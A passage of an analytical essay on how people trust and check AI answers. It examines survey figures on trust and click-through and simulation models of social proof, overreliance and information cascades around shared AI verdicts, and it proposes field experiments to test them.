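Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of other factors associated with trust, grouped into four "pathways". One covered knowledge, including training. The motivational pathway covered the benefits people expect or get from AI, and another covered their concerns about its risks. The institutional pathway covered whether people think current laws and safeguards are adequate and whether they have confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. It had the strongest influence on trust, followed by the motivational pathway.

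None of the four pathways measures how many other people use AI, so the model can't show whether popularity matters more or less than safeguards. The model also relies on answers each person gave in one sitting. Someone who is generally trusting may say yes to questions about the government, companies and AI, and part of that general trust would then appear in the model as an effect of the government's safeguards. "Influence" here means that the answers are correlated in the pattern the researchers expected.

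### What users think of the answers

The latest edition of the Oxford survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, compared with 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

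Most users trust the answers they get. The share who do is 75% for factual questions, 76% for advice and 72% for news.

The 75% is not directly comparable with the 29% who trusted ChatGPT in 2025, so the two figures don't show that trust more than doubled. The 29% measures trust in a brand among the whole population, including people who had never heard of ChatGPT. The 75% measures trust in AI answers among people who choose to ask AI factual questions. Anyone who tried this once and thought the answers were bad has probably stopped, and so isn't among the people who answered.

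Simon also reports why people use AI, and people could give more than one reason. The most common was getting faster and easier answers (64%), followed by being able to ask questions in ordinary language (56%). Only 21% said that AI gives them more reliable information than other sources. He concludes that trust isn't central to why people use these systems.

The question was about AI being *more* reliable than other sources, though. A person could think a chatbot and an encyclopaedia are equally reliable and use the chatbot because it is quicker. The findings that 75% trust the answers and 21% prefer them for reliability are therefore compatible.

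### Who says they check

Several surveys have asked whether people verify AI answers by following the links that come with them. In the 2025 survey, 54% of people had seen an AI-written answer above their search results in the previous week. Half of these people trusted such answers and 20% distrusted them. Asked how often they clicked through to the source, 33% said always or often, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

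Among people who trusted the answers, 46% said they always or often followed the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The experiment by Ding and colleagues might suggest the opposite, since checked answers got lower trust ratings there. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may click to find out more rather than to check, or may come to trust the answers because the sources support them. A third possibility is that people who distrust the AI answer scroll past it to the ordinary results and never need its links.

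Chatbot users seem to think about checking the news more often than users of search engines or social media. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on news habits, people who clicked from a chatbot to a news source were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about the source. Wanting more detail was still their most common reason, at 51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. The yearly report uses a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, though researchers asked about clicking in only 27 of those markets (Reuters Institute, 2026).

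In that chapter, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click from an AI chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is easy to misread because only 9% of people in the 27 markets used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, a little under half say they always or often click through, though rounding allows anything from 37% to 53%.

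That is a higher rate than other sources suggest. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a UK study by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The study was for a trade body of online publishers, which has an interest in a low figure because its members lose visitors when people don't click. People who use chatbots for news are also unusual, since the most intensive news followers are more likely to do it (18%) than those who get news once a day (7%).

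All of these figures are self-reported, and most people would rather describe themselves as careful. Ding and colleagues recorded what participants did and found much less checking. The two kinds of figure measure different things, since a person who "often" clicks may still leave most answers unchecked, but the surveys probably overstate how much users check.

In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, reported by the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures are for employees, not the public. The first is easily confused with the share of all respondents who use AI regularly, which is also 66%.

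The 56% is probably too low, because it counts only mistakes that somebody noticed, though some employees may also have blamed AI for their own mistakes. The figure does show that many AI errors at work come to light, unlike in the tenant's case, and that the people who made them keep using the tools. They can admit this in a survey without consequences, but at work 57% hide their use of AI and present its output as their own. Their colleagues will therefore underestimate how many people around them use AI, and they can't check work that they don't know a machine wrote.

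Four in five respondents to the survey by Gillespie and colleagues said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as reliability monitoring, human oversight or independent testing. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, however, accuracy labels changed which systems participants chose but not how often they used one. It is easy to tell a pollster that independent testing would increase your trust, and few people would say that it wouldn't.

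### Which came first

According to the news chapter, 20% of people across all markets trusted news from AI chatbots, including 44% of chatbot users and 17% of everyone else. These figures are consistent if about a tenth of people are users, which matches the 10% who said they used chatbots for news every week.

| Of 1,000 people | Trust chatbot news | Don't trust it or have no view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
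| Use a chatbot for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Don't | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

Users are about two and a half times as likely as non-users to trust chatbot news, which could mean that using it builds trust. Similarly, 22% of the people who trust chatbot news use it, compared with 7% of the others, which could mean that trust leads to use. The Reuters Institute prefers the second explanation, arguing that getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, but the four numbers in the table are consistent with either.

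Two different histories would produce exactly this table. In the first, 197 people trusted chatbot news from the start. Of these, 44 tried it, as did 56 of the 803 others, and using it changed nobody's opinion. In the second, 170 people trusted it from the start, and 100 people tried it for reasons unrelated to trust. Of these 100, 17 already trusted it, and 27 of the other 83, about a third, came to trust it because they used it.

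Repeating the survey would help a little to distinguish the two histories. Trust in the whole population would stay at about 20% in the first and rise from 17% to 20% in the second. But Simon and colleagues would dismiss a difference only slightly smaller than that as noise in their own smaller samples, and many other things can move trust by three points in a year. Researchers would do better to question the same people before and after they start using a chatbot.

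Use and trust may also have a common cause. Young people and those with a strong interest in news are more likely to use chatbots for it. If young people are also more inclined to trust new technology, use and trust would go together even if neither affected the other. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies are more likely than people in advanced economies to use AI regularly (80% against 58%) and to be willing to trust it (57% against 39%). These differences remained after controlling for age and education, but AI may be more useful where doctors and other professionals are scarce. Across everyone surveyed, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% of the variation in AI use, whichever one influences the other.

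The table also shows that 153 of the 197 people who trust news from chatbots, or more than three quarters, don't use chatbots for news. Their trust can't come from regularly getting news this way, although some may have tried it once or may use chatbots for other things. It could come from the technology's reputation, from friends, or from seeing that everyone else seems to use it. This pattern would appear if popularity raised trust, but it would also appear if some people simply like the sound of AI.

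To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask people how widely they think others use a system. Simon and colleagues did this for journalism, asking people how often they thought journalists used AI for various tasks and how comfortable they were with each. For correcting spelling and grammar, 55% were comfortable with AI and 51% thought journalists regularly used it. For artificial presenters, 19% were comfortable and 20% thought journalists regularly used them. Either people accept what they believe is common practice, or they assume that journalists mostly do what seems acceptable to them.

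People don't always approve of AI where they think it is widely used. About 51% of people thought that news organisations used AI always or often, and pessimists about this use outnumbered optimists. The figure was 67% for search engine companies, but there optimists outnumbered pessimists.

A third of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. This kind of trust rests on the belief that someone else has done the checking, but we can't tell from surveys whether that belief leads people to trust the news or the other way around.

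AI answers in search engines come closer to a natural experiment, because people see them without choosing to. If exposure alone built trust, trust should be highest in the countries where the most people see these answers. Among the six countries surveyed in 2025, the UK had one of the highest shares of people who had seen an AI answer in the past week, at 64%, but the lowest trust in them. In Japan, just under half had seen one, and trust was among the highest. Two countries are too few to settle the question, since the British may be harder to please in general, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that people come to trust whatever they see often.

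France could provide a better test. Google hadn't introduced its AI summaries there when YouGov did the 2025 survey, which is probably why only 29% of French respondents had seen an AI answer to a search. In March 2026, France was the only country covered by the news report that still lacked them. Researchers could ask the same trust questions in France and neighbouring countries just before a French launch and some months after it, then compare the changes. French users wouldn't have chosen the summaries, so a rise in trust only in France would be good evidence that use had caused it.

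## Models of when people stop checking AI answers

The surveys show that many people accept AI answers without checking them, but not whether they do so because others do. Two papers from August 2026 model groups in which people skip checking because others do. One simulates colleagues who share an AI assistant and can see how the others use it. The other describes a line of people who judge the same news story after seeing the same AI verdict on it.

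### Solving, accepting or checking

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people working through 100 tasks each. On each task, a person solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks the AI's answer. The utility of each option is the result the person expects from it minus its cost. A right answer is worth 1 and a partly right one 0.5.

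| Option | Expected result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solve alone | The person's own chance of success | Effort, which is greater for hard tasks and less able people |
| Accept unchecked | Trust: the believed chance that the answer is right, plus half the believed chance that it is partly right | Using the AI |
| Check | The same, plus what the person gains by improving partly right answers and by catching wrong ones and solving the task alone | Using the AI, plus checking, which costs more for hard tasks |

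Suppose someone believes the AI's answers are right 70% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 20%. Accepting an answer is worth 0.75 to her, before any penalty for using the AI. If she checks, she expects to raise a partly right answer from 0.5 to 0.75, catch half of the wrong answers, and solve half of those tasks herself. Checking is then worth 0.70 + 0.075 + 0.05, or 0.825, before penalties. The model's penalty for checking is 0.20 times the difficulty of the task, which runs from 0 to 1, so the extra 0.075 justifies checking only when the difficulty is below 0.38. Because her belief about the AI's accuracy is an average over all tasks, she skips checking on hard tasks, where the AI makes more mistakes.

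People in the model usually choose the option with the highest utility. At the default setting, a utility lead of 0.1 makes one option 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another. After choosing, they update their trust. Someone who checked learns whether the answer was right. Someone who accepted it without checking gets a weaker signal that also makes the answer look better than it was, because errors can go unnoticed.

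### What people pick up from colleagues

Biswas first let people learn from their colleagues' results. With an unreliable AI and hard tasks, people's levels of trust became more similar, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. This score is an average over all choices, counting 1 for accepting a wrong answer, 0.5 for accepting a partly right one and 0 for anything else.

Average trust stayed the same because sharing results works like averaging. If one person's trust is 0.4 and another's is 0.8, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they end up at 0.5 and 0.7. They agree more, but the average is still 0.6. It made no difference whether a few people had most of the connections, or whether people counted the same colleague's evidence more than once. In Eyster and Rabin's model, double counting made naive crowds certain of wrong answers. Here, the simulated colleagues pass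 on a fair sample of the AI's results, and the model caps how much evidence a belief can rest on, so new evidence can always move it.

Colleagues who pass on opinions instead of results can shift the group's average trust. When the best-connected people started out the most sceptical, trust settled at 0.455 instead of 0.530, and overreliance fell slightly, from 0.299 to 0.272. When they started out the most trusting, trust rose to 0.549.

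The large changes came when people could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked. Biswas raised the utility of accepting an answer unchecked by *s* times the share of colleagues who had just done the same. As *s* rose from 0 to 0.6, checking fell from 29% to 0.2% of choices and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Most of the drop in checking had happened by *s* = 0.3, when only 4% of choices involved a check. Overreliance could not go much above 0.52, because this AI's answers are worth only about 0.5 on average.

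Biswas calls this pull social proof, but it works as a norm because it makes accepting answers more attractive without directly changing what anyone believes about the AI. This indirectly raises trust a little, because people who don't check miss the AI's errors. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.497 among people who learned by checking and 0.534 among people who did not. A survey of trust would probably miss a change this small, even though checking had almost disappeared.

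### Where a group settles

To see whether a group can get stuck, Biswas reduces the model to a choice between accepting unchecked and being careful. If being careful has an advantage of *c*, the share *u* of people who accept unchecked settles where

u = σ(θ(su − c)).

Here θ is how decisively people follow the better option, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The formula compares the pull from others, *su*, with the advantage of care.

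With θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.30, the equation becomes u = σ(6u − 3). If 40% of the group accept answers unchecked at the start, the pull is 0.24, which is less than 0.30, so only 35% do so in the next round. This weakens the pull further, and the share drops to 29%, then 23%, until it settles at 7%. If 60% accept answers unchecked at the start, the share rises instead and settles at 93%, even though the people, the AI and the effort of checking are the same.

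A group in which 93% accept answers unchecked is hard to move. If a company makes care more worthwhile by raising *c* from 0.30 to 0.33, 88% still accept them unchecked. Once *c* passes 0.34, the high resting point disappears and the share falls to about 4%. If the company then let *c* fall back to 0.30, the share would stay low, near 7%. This resembles lock-in, except that reliance persists rather than trust.

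The group has two possible stable outcomes only if θ times *s* is above 4 and *c* is within a certain range, 0.26 to 0.34 in this example. If *c* is below that range, nearly everyone ends up accepting answers without checking them, wherever the group started, and if *c* is above it, nearly everyone ends up careful.

The full simulation showed no lock-in. Biswas started some runs with low trust and others with high trust, and at every value of *s* they ended in the same state, even when people were three times as decisive. Checking fell smoothly as the pull increased. The formula assumes that everyone has the same *c* and that it never changes. In the simulation, *c* depends on each person's trust and skill and on the task, so the group as a whole doesn't stay in the narrow range.

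Differences in *c* between people can by themselves remove the two resting points. Suppose *c* is 0.10 for half the group and 0.50 for the other half, so the average is still 0.30. The share of people who accept answers without checking then settles at 50% wherever it starts. That share is 88% in the first half and 12% in the second.

Real people seem to differ at least this much. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six questions with a chatbot's answer on screen and a web search one click away. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the participants, 82 looked at sources other than AI for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they looked.

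If the simulation is more accurate, how much a group checks depends on the current strength of the pull, not on the group's history, so weakening the pull should bring checking back. But checking would also decline gradually, which Biswas points out is harder to notice than a sudden drop.

### Three remedies

Biswas tested three remedies on hard tasks with a poor AI and *s* at 0.3. Regret in the table is the utility people lose compared with always choosing the option that is really best for them. It is a fairer measure than overreliance, because even someone who always makes the best choice will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

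| Remedy | Change in the model | Choices checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | 0.22 |
| Let people see colleagues checking | Adds a pull of 1.0 towards checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Dampen the signal of unchecked use | Cuts its pull from 0.3 to 0.18 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking cheaper | Cuts its cost by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking visible works because people then herd towards checking instead of towards accepting answers. Making checking easier is the weakest remedy because colleagues still influence people to accept answers, and it even raises regret slightly.

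The remedies were not tested at equal strength. Visible checking had more than three times the pull of unchecked use, and weaker versions gave only a partial recovery. A separate analysis by Biswas found that, for a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of checking had the largest effect on overreliance of any setting. The ranking of the three remedies may therefore not hold at other strengths. But the experiment with the one-click web search suggests that making checking easy isn't enough, since nearly a third of participants never looked at a source other than AI.

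In these runs, everyone checking everything is a good outcome only because the AI was so poor. With a reliable AI, a norm of always checking would waste time, and Biswas did not test the remedies in that case.

Letting people see each other's use of AI can also make them use it too little. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double pay. Workers who knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Those who knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

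Almog had told the workers that the evaluator would judge them only on expected accuracy, but they were still right to worry about how following the AI would look. When some of them later rated other workers, they marked people down slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for one wrong answer, although their own pay depended on picking the most accurate person. In Biswas's simulation, visible use of AI can only attract imitators. In an office where using AI looks bad, people may hide it, which keeps their coworkers from copying them. More than half of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they hide their use.

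### One verdict for everyone

In the simulation, people can find out whether an answer is right if they make the effort to check. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a setting where nobody can find out. It adds an AI to the basic cascade model. People decide in turn whether a news story is true. As in the basic model, each person has a private impression and sees the earlier judgments, but everyone also sees the same AI verdict, like a label that a social media platform attaches to the story.

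Suppose readers' impressions are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. An impression then shifts the odds that a story is true by a factor of 2.3, and the AI's verdict shifts them by a factor of 4. If the verdict is "true" and the first reader's impression is "false", the odds are still 1.7 to 1 that the story is true, so she says "true". She would repeat the verdict whatever her impression, so the cascade starts with her, and everyone repeats the verdict even in the 20% of cases where it is wrong.

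This happens whenever the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, a condition that Lu and colleagues call the Gateway. A naive observer who sees ten readers agree would put the odds that they are right at about 4,800 to 1. The AI's verdict is the only evidence, and it justifies odds of only 4 to 1.

When the AI is less accurate, readers can still overturn its verdict. If it is right 60% of the time, its verdict shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so the first reader goes by her own impression. If she agrees with the verdict, everyone after her copies it. If she disagrees, the second reader also goes by his own impression. Once two readers in a row have disagreed with the verdict, later readers reject it too.

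The result depends on how accurate people think the AI is compared with themselves, and they may be mistaken. The table uses the paper's formulas and assumes that people's impressions are right 70% of the time. "Less accurate" covers any belief that puts the AI's accuracy between 50% and 70%.

| AI's real accuracy | People think it is | Crowd right when AI is right | Crowd right when AI is wrong | Crowd right overall |
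|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | More accurate than they are | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | Less accurate than they are | 89% | 62% | 83% |
| 60% | More accurate than they are | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | Less accurate than they are | 89% | 62% | 78% |

Too much trust in a weak AI does far more damage than too little trust in a strong one. Slightly too little trust in the strong AI raises the crowd's accuracy from 80% to 83%, because people reveal some of what they know before the copying starts. Trust that is well calibrated for each person is therefore not always best for the group. In this example, the AI must be right more than 84% of the time for a crowd to do better by following it. If following a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as overturning a right one, that figure rises to 94%.

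Lu and colleagues assume that a reader whose evidence is evenly balanced sides with the public record. In the urn example, such a player went by her own ball, so copying began only once one answer was two guesses ahead. Under Lu and colleagues' rule and without an AI, the second reader already copies the first, and the crowd is right only 70% of the time. Under the urn rule it would be right 84% of the time, more often than in any row of the table. The rows are the same under either rule, because the evidence in those cases never balances exactly. Whether a shared AI is better than none therefore depends on what undecided people do, and the laboratory players, who tended to stick with their own evidence, were closer to the urn rule.

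### How people weighed the verdict

Lu and colleagues compared the model with real behaviour using data from *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which 538 American online workers judged whether COVID-19 news stories were real or fake. For each of ten stories, participants gave a first judgment, saw what earlier participants had decided and then gave a final judgment. The researchers formed 480 sequences of participants, most with eleven people, over 40 stories. One group saw no AI verdict, another saw one before the first judgment, and a third saw one after it. The verdict was right for 30 of the 40 stories, but participants did not learn which ones during the experiment.

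People's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. If people had known this and reasoned carefully, they would have given one AI verdict as much weight as 18 impressions, and everyone would have repeated it. But only about 65% of the people who went first agreed with the verdict. Everyone in a sequence agreed with it 4% of the time when it came before the first judgment and 12% of the time when it came after.

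The AI's verdict still swayed the groups. The majority in a sequence was right 71% of the time when the verdict was right and 33% to 38% of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 54% without an AI. Across all the stories, groups with an AI were right about 62% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had repeated the verdict. With impressions this weak, following the AI is the better choice once it is right more than 53% of the time, so these groups trusted it too little.

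Lu and colleagues used participants' choices to estimate how much weight they gave each kind of evidence. On average, participants who saw the verdict after their first judgment gave it half the weight of their own impression and 3.5 times the weight of one earlier participant's judgment. Participants who saw the verdict first gave it about as much weight as six earlier participants' judgments. A platform that shows its label before people have read the story may therefore get more agreement but learn less from that agreement.

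The averages combine different kinds of people. About 46% of participants gave their own impression much more weight than the verdict. About 20% gave the verdict at least as much weight as their own impression, enough that the first such person in a line would start copying the AI. The other 34% didn't clearly fit either type. These results come from one experiment on one subject that participants knew very little about, so the shares could be quite different where users have real knowledge.

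The sequences also differed from cascades in two ways. The AI's effect on a group's accuracy didn't change as more people joined, and about a third of the sequences settled on the opposite of the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Some stories apparently looked true, or false, to nearly everyone, whereas the model assumes that people's mistaken impressions are independent of each other.

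### Separate verdicts

Lu and colleagues then simulated giving each person a separate AI verdict instead of showing everyone the same one. In this setup, copying the AI no longer hides the evidence, because each copied verdict is new. In a crowd where 60% were sceptics and 40% over-trusted the AI, separate verdicts raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% when the AI was right 85% of the time, and from 77% to 88% when it was right 60% of the time.

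They also tried calling in an expert when a crowd takes unusually long to agree. A wrong verdict slows a crowd only slightly. When readers' impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI is less accurate than that, copying begins on average with reader 2.6 if the verdict is right and reader 3.2 if it is wrong. People who over-trust the AI agree at once, so the remedy fails where they most need it. In the mixed crowd with the stronger AI, the simulation called the expert for only 13% of stories.

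Separate verdicts help this much only if the AIs make different mistakes. A platform could use models from several companies, but those models often make the same mistakes. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap, because two sensible forecasters will both look wrong when something unlikely happens.

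If two AIs are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the odds that a verdict they agree on is right are 16 to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the odds are 4.75 to 1, hardly better than the 4 to 1 for a single AI's verdict. *The Decision to Verify* found a similar result among real users. Participants who consulted another AI did better on questions where the first chatbot was right, but not detectably better on questions where it was wrong.

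### What a field study could test

Neither model lets people choose between rival systems, see how many users each one has, or correct their beliefs using a published test. So neither can show whether evidence of reliability would outweigh popularity. Both hold the AI's accuracy constant, although companies update their products often. Biswas didn't fit the simulation to data and presents its results as directions of change, not forecasts.

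A company could test those predictions by randomly assigning teams to one of three versions of an AI assistant. The first would show how many colleagues accepted similar answers unchecked, the second would show how many checked, and the third would show neither. The company would then record how often people open sources or test the answer. Compared with the third version, checking should fall with the first and rise with the second. If the company also included some answers it knew to be wrong, it could see whether the extra checking catches errors.

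Data on colleagues' influence mostly concern who starts using a tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study at Microsoft, found that engineers had 54% higher odds of trying an AI coding agent if at least a quarter of the colleagues who regularly reviewed their code had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. Engineers who review each other's code do similar work, so some may have started for the same reasons rather than because of their colleagues. The study didn't measure checking, but if the same influence applied to skipping checks, θ times *s* in the tipping formula would be at most about 1.7, well below the 4 needed for two resting points.

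An experiment based on Lu and colleagues' model could show some groups one shared AI verdict and others separate ones, then count how often each group overturns a wrong verdict and how often it keeps a right one. Both counts are needed because a group that always follows the AI and one that partly corrects it can have almost the same overall accuracy.

To look for lock-in, the company would have to stop displaying unchecked use after a few months and keep recording. Under the simple formula, a group that had stopped checking could stay that way, but under the full simulation it should return to its earlier rate of checking.
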